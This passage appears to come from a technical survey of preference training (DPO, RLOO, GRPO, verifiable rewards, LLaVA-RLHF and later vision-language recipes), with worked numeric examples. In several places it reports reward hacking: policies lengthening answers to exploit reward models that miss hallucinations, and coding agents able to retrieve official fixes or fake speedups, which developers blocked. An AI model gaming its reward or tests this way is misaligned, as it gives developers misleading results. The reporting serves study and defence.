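The derivation assumes that the loss determines the policy's probability for every response, but a real dataset contains only a few responses to each prompt. The loss depends only on the probabilities of those responses. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that a model can also give the sky prompt a garbled answer that appears in no pair.

| Response | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
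|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 73.5% | 15% |
| B | 49% | 24.5% | 5% |
| Garbled | 2% | 2% | 80% |

Both policies favour A over B by 3 to 1, which matches the annotators' votes, so both have the lowest possible DPO loss. But Policy 2 is useless, because it writes the garbled answer four times out of five. PPO would sample that answer during training, the reward model would score it, and a low score would make it less likely. The KL penalty would also be large. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that DPO can end up favouring responses outside the preference data. PPO's protection depends on how accurately the reward model scores such responses, and those scores can also be wrong, as they were for the policy that stopped using spaces.

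The loss also allows the chosen response to become less likely. If the log-probability of A fell from −30 to −32 and that of B from −40 to −47, the gap would again be 0.5 and the loss 0.47.

DPO cannot use prompts without labels, whereas PPO can, because the reward model scores whatever the policy generates. *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how DPO policies behave on unfamiliar inputs compared with policies trained on an explicit reward.

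Online DPO, described earlier, recovers some of this, but it loses most of DPO's simplicity because it must generate responses during training and needs people or a judge to label each new pair.

### RLOO and GRPO: several responses instead of a value model

PPO's value model predicts the average reward the policy gets on a prompt. A simpler way to estimate this is to sample several responses to the prompt and average their rewards.

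REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others. For $G$ responses with rewards $R_1$ to $R_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, dates from 1992. *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool and colleagues, 2019) described the leave-one-out baseline, and *Back to Basics* (2024) used it to train language models from human feedback. Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, so subtracting it does not change the average gradient, just as with a value model.

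*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response with the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the sky prompt. A and B score 1.3 and 0.2 as before, and two new responses, C and D, score 0.9 and −0.4. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.65.

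| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 0.23 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.46 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| D | −0.4 | 0.80 | −1.20 | −1.38 |

Both methods make A and C more likely and B and D less likely. Including a response's own reward in the mean has little effect, because it only multiplies every RLOO advantage by $(G-1)/G$, which is 0.75 here.

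Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because its effect differs from prompt to prompt. If the four scores had been 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the best response would still have a GRPO advantage of 1.41, higher than A's in the table. RLOO would give it 0.013. A difference of 0.01 in a learned reward is probably noise, but GRPO can still make large updates based on it. Qi and colleagues raised the same objection to normalising advantages in PPO.

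RLOO and GRPO also update the policy differently. RLOO in its basic form treats the whole response as one action and does not clip, while GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratios and clipping. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, notes that GRPO also moves the KL term from the reward into the loss. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) treats PPO, GRPO and RLOO as interchangeable ways to approximate the same goal of maximising a KL-penalised reward.

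#### How many responses to sample

The RLOO baseline is an estimate, which adds variance to the advantage. If a prompt's rewards have variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage has variance $\sigma^2 G/(G-1)$ with $G$ responses, compared with $\sigma^2$ for a perfect value model. The increase is 33% with four responses and 7% with 16.

Larger groups are still useful for hard problems when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If every response in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, every response fails in 81% of groups of four, 44% of groups of 16 and 19% of groups of 32. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its open model, uses 16 responses per prompt in its main reinforcement learning stage. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company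 Z.ai, uses 32 for its reasoning stage.

GRPO saves memory but has to generate several full attempts at each prompt. Generating sixteen attempts takes little compute for a short question but a lot for a coding task with 200 steps, where the slowest attempt can also hold up the rest. Both teams therefore run generation and training at the same time for such tasks, which means training on responses from a slightly older policy.

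Without a value model, every token in a response also gets the same advantage, which is −0.46 throughout response B. Losing the per-token differences may matter little in practice, since Li and colleagues found that the predictions of PPO's value models were nearly flat.

#### Changes since the original GRPO

The GLM-5 team removed the KL term from its reasoning stage to speed up improvement. It also set the clipping range to 0.8–1.28 instead of the symmetric 0.8–1.2, which lets rare but useful tokens gain probability a little faster.

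The team's loss also includes a filter for the mismatch between generation and training software. It divides the probability the training software gives each token by the probability the generation software gave it. If the ratio is between 0.5 and 2, the filter multiplies the token's contribution by it, and otherwise it drops the token. For example, a token with a probability of 0.04 in generation and 0.10 in training has a ratio of 2.5, so it has no effect on the update.

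The team kept a loss that averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over the responses, so each token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the influence of a token in a 1,000-token answer. As a side effect, a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one.

### Verifiable rewards: no learned reward

For some prompts, a program can replace the reward model. It extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with the known answer, or runs code against hidden tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. According to the RLHF Book, Lambert and his co-workers coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for this method in their work on Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024.

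DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, made the approach famous. Its reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Training this long against a learned reward would risk the over-optimisation described in the previous section. But a correct final answer stays correct however far the policy moves from the reference model, which is one reason the GLM-5 team could drop the KL term.

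The rule can still be a poor measure of what the developer wants. NVIDIA's coding agents must fix a fault in a software project and pass hidden tests, but the project's history can contain the official fix. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA therefore deleted all later versions of the project from the agent's workspace and blocked commands that could download them again. Moonshot AI took similar precautions for its open-weight model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026). According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the reward for writing fast GPU code penalises storing earlier inputs or lowering numerical precision to make the code look faster, and the model earns no reward for a web page that fails to build or shows a faked result.

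The reward can also depend on more than whether the answer is correct. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, a search agent trained mainly with REINFORCE, multiplies the reward for step $i$ of a correct attempt by $\gamma^{T-i}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. If $\gamma$ were 0.95, the first step's reward would be multiplied by 0.63 in a 10-step success but only 0.14 in a 40-step success, so the agent learns to finish sooner.

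NVIDIA used rewards to teach its model to admit uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains from answering only if

$$p - k(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

With $k = 1$ the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with $k = 3$ when it is more than 75% sure. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* adjusted the reward for declining throughout training to balance accuracy against invented answers. On a test of how often the model avoids making things up, its score rose from 4.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 46.3 after the main reinforcement learning stage and 78.7 in the finished model. The later stages included other kinds of training, so the reward for declining may not explain the whole rise.

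Many requests have no such check. A program could test whether an answer to the sky prompt mentions short wavelengths, but not whether a child would understand it. Checks on "verifiable" tasks can also be unreliable. The GLM-5 team used judge models as well as test programs to decide whether answers in mathematics and science were right, and a judge model can be fooled. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI combined verifiable rewards with a "self-critique" reward for open-ended tasks, for which the model judged its own responses against written criteria.

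### How PPO compares with its substitutes

*Direct Preference Optimization* reported that DPO, with almost no tuning, did as well as PPO or better. Independent comparisons in 2024 were less favourable to DPO.

Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on dialogue and programming, and PPO did better in every case. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of problems when it could write 1,000 programs for each and submit ten. AlphaCode, an older DeepMind system with 41 billion parameters, solved 16.4%. That margin is not over DPO, and the reward came from running tests instead of from a model of human preferences. The result is therefore better evidence for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks than for the full three-step pipeline. Xu and colleagues also found that PPO needed careful tuning, including large batches and normalised advantages,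 but Qi and colleagues later advised against normalising advantages.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is more useful for deciding where to spend money, because it changed one part of the process at a time. The team trained 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 models and tested them on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and other skills.

| Change | Largest gain |
|---|---|
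| Better preference data | 8% in instruction following and truthfulness |
| A larger reward model for PPO | 5% in mathematics, very little elsewhere |
| PPO instead of DPO | 2.5% in mathematics, 1.2% in general areas |

Better data helped most, and it helped whichever algorithm the team used. PPO's advantage was small for a method that takes twice as much memory and has to generate responses throughout training.

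The 2025 *RewardBench 2* experiments described earlier found even less benefit from PPO. With one 8-billion-parameter model on nine standard tests, PPO only matched DPO, and it did worse when the reward model did not suit the policy.

More recent work mostly compares PPO with GRPO on reasoning. Shen and colleagues used a value model and got slightly better results than GRPO. This supports keeping a value model for long reasoning, but their tests used verifiable rewards, so the result is only weak evidence about training on human preferences.

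PPO seems worth the extra resources when training can produce better responses than any in the dataset and the reward scores them higher, as in programming and mathematics. For general chat, a team with a limited budget would probably gain more from better preference pairs. But Lambert writes in his chapter on training recipes that reinforcement learning continues to outperform simpler methods in post-training, although he admits that the benefit is hard to quantify.

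### Where preference rewards sit in current recipes

The leading closed laboratories do not publish their full training recipes. Lambert writes that by 2026 models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it uses human comparisons, or whether any of that training still uses PPO. The best evidence comes from open models.

| Model | Learned preference reward | Optimiser |
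|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Yes, a scalar reward model | PPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | No, the policy trains directly on the pairs | DPO for preferences, PPO for verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Yes, in the final stage | GRPO |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | Learned reward models in the general stage, with unspecified training data | GRPO without a KL term for reasoning |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | Yes, a generative judge for chat | GRPO in the main stage |
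| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | None mentioned in codepointer's account | Not named in codepointer's account |

Tülu 3 uses preference data and PPO in separate stages. The Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned the model on about a million examples, then ran DPO on about a million preference pairs that included the model's own responses. The final stage used PPO on about 10,000 prompts, with verifiable rewards instead of a learned reward. The DPO stage did most to improve the model's manner in conversation.

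DeepSeek-R1's developers kept a learned preference reward but used it only in the last stage of training. They first fine-tuned the base model on more than 100,000 filtered reasoning samples, then ran reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards until progress levelled off. They used the resulting model to generate most of a new dataset of about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and fine-tuned again on that dataset. The last stage combined preference reward models with further verifiable rewards to refine the model for general use.

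The GLM-5 team also left human-style behaviour until after reasoning and agent training. Its general stage aims for correct answers, emotional intelligence and quality on tasks such as translation or role-play, and it combines three kinds of reward. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can check. Scalar reward models give steady scores and train efficiently, but the policy exploits their weaknesses more easily. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. In describing this stage, the team does not say whether the learned models were trained on human comparisons, so GLM-5 is evidence that learned rewards are still in use, but not that they still rely on human annotators.

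The team also added responses written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tended to produce wordy, formulaic answers. InstructGPT's training had also begun with human-written answers, but only because nothing better was available.

#### Preference training for one specialist among many

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* has the most detailed recent account of a preference reward. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models, called teachers, for skills such as coding, search and chat, and combined them into one model. The chat teacher went through several rounds of RLHF. After each round, the team tested it for weaknesses and collected new data to address them.

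Its reward came from a generative reward model that scored and ranked two responses to the same conversation. If the team supplied written principles, the model assessed the responses against each one before giving overall scores, and only the overall scores became the reward. By changing the principles, the team could change what it rewarded from one round to the next without retraining the reward model.

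NVIDIA built this judge from the Ultra model itself, because larger and more capable policies had increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models. Reasoning before judging reduced the problem but did not solve it. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size made little difference to when over-optimisation set in, but their policies were much smaller than NVIDIA's. NVIDIA did not publish measurements of the effect.

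NVIDIA also mixed RLHF data into the training of its instruction-following teacher, which was otherwise rewarded for passing format checks, scoring well with AI judges and declining to answer when unsure. This kept the teacher from overfitting to those narrower tests and losing the qualities that people like. Here preference training serves partly to limit the effect of other rewards, as the KL penalty does in the original pipeline.

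#### Merging the specialists

The method that combines the teachers is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student model writes a response, and the teacher for that kind of prompt gives its own probability for each token. The advantage of a token is the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's:

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

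If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.2, the advantage is −1.39. Each token gets its own advantage, unlike in GRPO, so one response per prompt is enough. On average, training reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, whereas the KL penalty in PPO keeps the policy close to a frozen earlier copy. NVIDIA's version still uses PPO-style clipping.

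The GLM-5 team applied the same idea in its last step, using checkpoints from its own earlier stages as teachers to recover skills that later stages had weakened. Moonshot AI merged nine models into Kimi K3, one for each combination of three areas (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. codepointer describes rewards for token budgets and for several technical tasks, but does not explain how the general models learned to write answers that people prefer.

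Distillation transfers some skills better than others. On Multi-Challenge, a test of long conversations, the *Nemotron 3 Ultra* student's score rose from 60.3 to 63.8, slightly above its teacher's 63.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, its score rose only from 25.6 to 26.7, although the teacher scored 32.1. According to the team, a teacher can correct only what the student writes, so it cannot easily pass on lines of reasoning that the student almost never attempts. A preference for one phrasing or tone over another should transfer more easily, because the student can usually already produce both.

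## Applying the three steps to models that read images

A vision-language model accepts images, and sometimes video, as well as text, and answers in text. Because its output is a sequence of tokens, engineers can train it with the same losses and version of PPO as a text-only model. Judging its responses is harder, because a fluent and sensible answer can still be wrong about the picture.

### How a vision-language model is built

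*A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the most common design, in which a connector joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder divides the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connector converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same form as the language model's text tokens. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the words of the prompt.

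ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical example. The encoder has 532 million parameters, and the language model uses 20 billion for each token. Each patch measures 14 by 14 pixels, and the model averages every block of four neighbouring patches into one image token. A photo of 1,120 by 840 pixels gives 80 × 60 = 4,800 patches but only 40 × 30 = 1,200 image tokens.

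Some models compress images much further. The phone version of Apple's model turns an image of 672 by 672 pixels into 144 tokens, so each token covers about 56 by 56 pixels. Its fastest mode uses nine tokens for a whole image. This compression may lose small print or distant objects. A reward model with the same encoder and connector would have the same problem, so it could not reliably penalise the policy for misreading such details.

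### What an image changes in each step

Suppose a user attaches a photo of an orange sunset over an empty beach and asks, "Why is the sky this colour?" One response repeats the better answer from the earlier sky example, which is still true but explains a blue sky, not an orange one. Another response correctly explains that light from a low sun loses most of its blue on the way through the air, then adds that the orange glow is reflecting off the fishing boats. The photo shows no boats, so this claim is a visual hallucination, a statement that the image does not support.

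In the first step, annotators have to inspect the image as well as read the responses. In the second, the reward model has to be a vision-language model itself. Its loss is the same as for text-only models, except that the prompt includes the image.

This loss does not require the reward model to use the image. If annotators mostly choose the better-written response, the reward model can predict many of their choices from the text alone. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026) uses the term "modality bias" for both this kind of over-reliance on language and the opposite fault of over-reliance on superficial visual cues.

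In the third step, PPO still computes advantages and probability ratios only for the response tokens. The KL penalty also works as before, but it gives little protection against hallucination. A policy that left out the spaces between words received a large penalty because the reference model would almost never do so. But fishing boats are plausible in a description of a sunset, so the reference model may already give them a fair probability, and the penalty for adding them would then be small.

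### LLaVA-RLHF, the first run on images

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues describe what they believe was the first successful use of the pipeline on a vision-language model. They started from LLaVA, an open model that connects the CLIP image encoder to the language model Vicuna through a single linear layer.

LLaVA learned to hold conversations from about 150,000 synthetic dialogues. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote them from captions and object locations, so some of the dialogues described things that were not in the images. Accurate examples can also teach a model to hallucinate, because the people who write them do not know which details the model can detect in an image. If the image encoder does not capture the text on a sign, training the model to imitate an answer that quotes the sign teaches it to guess.

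The team first improved the fine-tuned model by combining 98,000 of the LLaVA conversations with about 122,000 examples from human-annotated datasets, including yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and captions. The team held back another 60,000 conversations for the preference stages.

#### Collecting the comparisons

For 10,000 of the held-back conversations, the team sampled new versions of the last response from the fine-tuned model. Crowdworkers then compared them in pairs. Collecting the comparisons cost about $3,000, or 30 cents each.

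Sun and colleagues instructed annotators to put honesty before helpfulness by choosing the response with fewer hallucinations, and considering which was more helpful only if the two tied. The team then trained one reward model on all the labels. Meta had used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness in Llama 2, and Sun's team considered a similar split but left it for later work.

Checking a response for false statements about a picture takes close attention. In one of the worked examples for the annotators, a response says that a cat's front paws are tucked under its chest, when they are in front of it. The version printed in the paper labels this response as the one with fewer hallucinations, but the explanation underneath says the opposite. If the annotators saw the same text, it may have confused some of them.

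#### Fitting PPO on one GPU

The PPO stage used about 72,000 prompts. For the LLaVA conversations, the team kept only the opening question, because later turns might already contain hallucinations. Training ran for about 500 steps of 512 responses each, with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and $\lambda = 1$.

Four models had to fit on each GPU, so the team trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of all the parameters. This method freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

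$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With the team's rank of 64, $B$ is 4,096 by 64 and $A$ is 64 by 4,096, so together they have about 0.5 million numbers to train, or 3% of the original. By the earlier memory estimate, a policy with 7 billion parameters then needs 14 GB for its frozen weights and a few more GB for the adapters, instead of 112 GB.

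The policy came in two sizes, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and both trained against a 13-billion-parameter reward model. The value model started as a copy of the reward model, so it too was nearly twice the size of the smaller policy. The larger reward model also read images at a higher resolution, 336 pixels across instead of 256.

### How the policy exploited missed hallucinations

In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. It had started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it had the same weakness in relating words to images. The policy learned to raise its score by writing longer responses, which could contain more false statements. This kind of over-optimisation is often called reward hacking.

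The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels on the new responses. Sun and colleagues thought this would be expensive, and they doubted that more labels would make a reward model better at recognising what an image shows. Instead, they gave the reward model written facts about each image. For most questions these were five captions written by people, and for some multiple-choice questions, three explanations of the right answer. The reward model received these facts both when it was trained on the comparisons and when it scored responses during PPO, but the policy never received them.

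In the sunset example, the reward model could catch the false mention of fishing boats by comparing the response with a caption such as "an empty beach at sunset". But captions describe only the main contents of a picture, so a false claim about a small detail could still pass. The method also needs training images that people have already described, which many public datasets provide. The finished model does not need captions because the reward model is used only during training.

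The team also added rules to the reward. When a question had a known answer, a correct response earned 2 extra points. A response that was cut off lost 8. A further term depended on length, with a coefficient $c$ for each type of question:

$$c \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{896}$$

| Type of question | c | Effect at 100 tokens | Effect at 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | −10 | −1.1 | −3.3 |
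| Detailed description | −40 | −4.5 | −13.4 |
| Complex reasoning | 2.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |

The length penalty was largest for detailed descriptions, where longer answers contain more claims about the image. For complex reasoning, longer answers received a slightly higher reward instead.

### Better ratings, but about as many hallucinations

The team tested the 7-billion-parameter model with and without each stage.

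| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| RLHF with facts and rules | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

LLaVA-Bench uses GPT-4 to rate open-ended answers, and a score of 100 means they are as good as those of text-only GPT-4. MMHal-Bench focuses on hallucination and rates answers from 0 to 6. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general visual ability.

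The larger reward model accounted for 5.6 of the 7.8 points gained on LLaVA-Bench, while the captions and rules added only 0.7. On MMHal-Bench, the larger reward model made no difference, and the score rose only when the team added the captions and rules. The team added the captions, the bonus for correct answers and the length term together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

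Even the best version of the smaller model scored slightly lower on MMBench after preference training. The 13-billion-parameter policy improved from 85.2 to 95.6 on LLaVA-Bench and from 57.5 to 60.1 on MMBench.

Some of the LLaVA-Bench gain may come from longer answers. The smaller model improved most on complex reasoning, from 95.0 to 109.5, and this was the only question type for which the reward favoured longer answers. Sun and colleagues note that automated judges may score wordy responses higher.

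#### The limits of a 96-question test

MMHal-Bench contains 96 questions, one for each combination of eight question types and 12 topics. GPT-4 judged each response against a list of the objects in the image and an answer written by a person, because its public interface did not accept images at the time. In a check on two models, its judgements of whether a response contained a hallucination matched human judgements 94% of the time.

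The benchmark also reports the share of responses with a hallucination, and that share did not fall.

| Model | Score after fine-tuning | Score after RLHF | Hallucination rate after fine-tuning | Hallucination rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.76 | 2.05 | 67% | 68% |
| 13B | 2.43 | 2.53 | 55% | 57% |

The score can rise while the rate stays the same because the score also rewards informative answers. A response with a hallucination gets 2 if it is very informative and 0 if it is not. An uninformative response without a hallucination gets 3, so a model can also score fairly well by giving evasive answers, as the paper acknowledges.

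With 96 questions, each hallucination rate has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest improvement or decline. Scores for individual question types are even less reliable, since each is based on 12 questions. On questions about objects that are not in the image, RLHF lowered the smaller model's score from 2.08 to 1.83 and raised the larger one's from 1.75 to 2.67. The experiment is good evidence that the pipeline can make a vision-language model's answers more appealing to an automated judge, but weak evidence that it reduces hallucination.

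The team also tried a less compute-intensive use of its reward model, as a filter. It discarded the lowest-scoring 30, 50 or 70% of the LLaVA data and fine-tuned on the rest. This raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 81.0 to at most 81.8 and left scores on the other tests largely unchanged. One likely reason for the small effect is that fine-tuning on good examples never penalises the model for its own hallucinations.

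Later projects collected more detailed labels. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that annotators for RLHF-V marked and corrected the hallucinated parts of each response, and that training concentrated on those parts. In the sunset example, an annotator would correct the fishing boats and leave the correct physics unchanged. The survey also reports that MM-RLHF gathered 120,000 human preference pairs, 12 times as many as LLaVA-RLHF.

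### A judge with a reference answer

A large company adapted the pipeline two years later for Seed1.5-VL. Annotators compared several responses to each prompt on a five-point scale. They highlighted problems such as hallucinations, explained them, and picked the response that would need the least editing. The latest reward model suggested a ranking before they began. This made labelling faster and more consistent, but it may have led annotators to accept some of the reward model's mistakes.

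ByteDance Seed added synthetic rankings for prompts with known answers. Other vision-language models checked a set of sampled responses. Correct answers in the required format ranked first, followed by wrong answers in that format, then wrong answers in the wrong format. The team avoided the simpler method of inserting errors into good responses because earlier studies had found that reward models trained on such data tend to learn to spot traces of the editing instead of real mistakes.

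ByteDance Seed uses a generative reward model, which reads the image, the prompt and two responses, then outputs a token for the response it prefers. To limit position bias, the team runs the model on both orderings and averages the results. For example, if a response gets a 0.8 chance of being better when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the average is 0.7. The team reports that this approach was more robust than a Bradley-Terry reward model, but gives no figures for the comparison.

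During PPO, the judge also receives a reference answer, which is either the known correct answer or the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model. A correct reference, much like the captions in LLaVA-RLHF, lets the judge check the policy's claims against text as well as the picture. A reference written by the fine-tuned model may itself contain hallucinations.

The team sampled several responses to each prompt and dropped the prompt if the highest reward was too close to the mean, because this meant the judge could not separate good responses from average ones. It also reduced the number of easy prompts, which it identified by a rapid rise in both reward and KL divergence early in training.

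#### Two kinds of reward in one PPO run

Seed1.5-VL trained on preference rewards and verifiable rewards together, with prompts for both in every batch. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a single value model could predict either. The value model started as a copy of the reward model and trained for 100 steps on the fine-tuned model's responses before PPO began.

| Setting | Preference prompts | Verifiable prompts |
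|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Generative judge | Rule or test |
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 4 or 8 |
| KL coefficient | 0.00001 | 0 |

One response per preference prompt is enough because the run has a value model. The KL penalty is so small that a divergence of 100 from the reference model would subtract only 0.001 from a reward of up to 1. The run must therefore have relied mainly on the quality of the judge, the clipping and the choice of prompts to limit over-optimisation.

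The judge is given only the final answer, not the reasoning before it, because ByteDance Seed wanted the policy to be free to explore different ways of thinking. The drawback is that the policy is not penalised for a false observation about the image unless it affects the answer.

The reinforcement learning took 60,000 GPU hours and the reward model 24,000, compared with 1.3 million for pretraining. Together, the two steps used about 6% as much GPU time as pretraining, so for a company that can afford to build such a model, computing power is not the main obstacle to preference training on images.

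### One reward model for text and images

Apple trained a single reward model on both text-only and image-text preference data. It also used grades for individual responses to regularise the reward model's scores. Much of what makes an answer helpful does not depend on whether the prompt contains a picture, so the text comparisons can probably help the reward model score responses to image prompts too. However, a reward model trained on a lot of text may judge those responses mainly by their wording.

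Training used RLOO as the optimiser and combined four groups of prompts. The reward model scored responses to general prompts with and without images, while rules checked the answers to mathematics problems and to science problems with images.

Reinforcement learning updated every parameter, including those of the image encoder. In principle, this lets the reward change what information the model extracts from a picture as well as what it writes. If the encoder discards the difference between a boat and a rock, no change to the language model can recover it. Updating the encoder could also damage visual skills that the prompts do not require, and Apple does not report a comparison with a frozen encoder.

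The company had also addressed hallucination before this stage by fine-tuning the model on questions that asked for information missing from the image, paired with answers that declined to provide it.

### How much the preference stage contributed

Neither company published a figure that isolates the effect of preference training on image tasks. Apple reports "significant gains" from reinforcement learning, especially in human preference. In its one direct comparison, the model trained with reinforcement learning had 16 wins for every 9 losses against the fine-tuned model, but that result comes from Apple's account of multilingual training and is not specific to images. Apple's human evaluation of image responses compares its finished models with those of other companies.

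ByteDance Seed tested how well Seed1.5-VL met the preferences of people who use its chatbot, Doubao. With search tools, the model had a usefulness rate of 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models differ in almost every part of their training, so the gap could have many causes. On HallusionBench, a public test of visual hallucination, Seed1.5-VL scored 60.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.7.

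The company also says that hallucination remains a significant problem for all vision-language models. When a picture conflicts with what the language model learned from text, the model tends to rely on what it learned. In the sunset example, the model would explain why the sky is blue. LLaVA-RLHF used a much smaller model and older methods, but its before-and-after tests are more informative about the preference stage than either company's results.

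### Recipes from 2026

In January 2026, StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* described a 10-billion-parameter open model that still used PPO with a value model. Its reinforcement learning began with 600 iterations on verifiable rewards, followed by 300 on a learned preference reward and 500 that taught the model to combine several attempts at a problem. The preference stage alone generated about 1.2 million responses, nearly five times as many as LLaVA-RLHF.

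The reward came from a generative model that compared each response with one from a stronger model, reasoned about the difference and then gave a score. This makes the stronger model's answer the main standard of accuracy. If the stronger model misreads the picture, the policy may lose reward for reading it correctly.

StepFun added penalties for faults that the judge might miss. Responses with invented references or links received no reward, and those that showed unjustified certainty or used the wrong language received a reduced one. The penalty for unjustified certainty could discourage guesses about unclear images, but none of the penalties involves directly checking a description against the image. StepFun calls the stage RLHF but, in describing the reward model, does not say whether people labelled the training data. Unlike Apple, StepFun kept the image encoder frozen throughout reinforcement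 learning.

A month later, Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) described a much larger open model from Moonshot AI, with about a trillion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on text alone because adding visual examples at that stage gave much worse results on visual tasks that required tools. The fine-tuned model could already work with images but sometimes ignored them. Reinforcement learning on tasks that require the image, such as counting objects or reading charts, helped correct this.

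That training also improved results on text. Accuracy rose from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and from 84.3% to 86.4% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. These gains came from rewards for correct outcomes, so a preference reward on images may not have the same effect. Encouraged by the gains, Kimi Team organised later training by skill instead of by type of input, with one generative reward model for both text and images.

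| System | Learned reward | Extra help with checking answers | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF (2023) | Scalar model | Captions and explanations | PPO |
| Seed1.5-VL (2025) | Generative judge, both orderings | Reference answer | PPO variant |
| Apple's models (2025) | One model for text and images | None described | RLOO |
| STEP3-VL-10B (2026) | Generative judge that reasons first | A stronger model's answer | PPO variant |
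| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Generative model for text and images | None described for joint training | Not named in the account of joint training |

Three of the five systems use PPO or a close variant, so the optimiser has carried over to images with little change. The reward model has changed more and is still difficult to test. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) built reward models without human preference labels. It froze a vision-language model and trained a small linear layer on top of one of the model's internal layers to score a real web caption above an altered version of it.

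Two such reward models, trained on separate halves of the altered captions, tied on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in how well they judged hallucinations. The researchers then retrained the linear layer on the policy's own responses, which an automatic checker had labelled. This cut hallucination in captions by 5.1 points on CHAIR, which measures how often captions mention objects that are not in the image. The retrained reward model scored lower than before on every reward benchmark, so a team that chose its reward model by benchmark score would have rejected it.

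## Applying them to models that generate images, video and sound

A vision-language model answers in text, so PPO can still use the probability of each token. Most image and video generators do not produce tokens. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it until a picture remains, and it does not directly give the probability of that picture. Researchers can still collect comparisons and fit a reward model much as before, but they had to redesign the third step, PPO.

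### Comparing pictures

Suppose the prompt "an orange sunset over an empty beach" produces two images. One looks like a photograph but includes fishing boats. The other shows an empty beach but looks badly drawn. Which image is better depends on whether matching the prompt matters more than appearance.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, gave annotators written criteria for such choices. Each prompt came from a real user and had four to nine images. Annotators rated each image for how well it matched the prompt, its visual fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked all the images. After two months, the team had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs.

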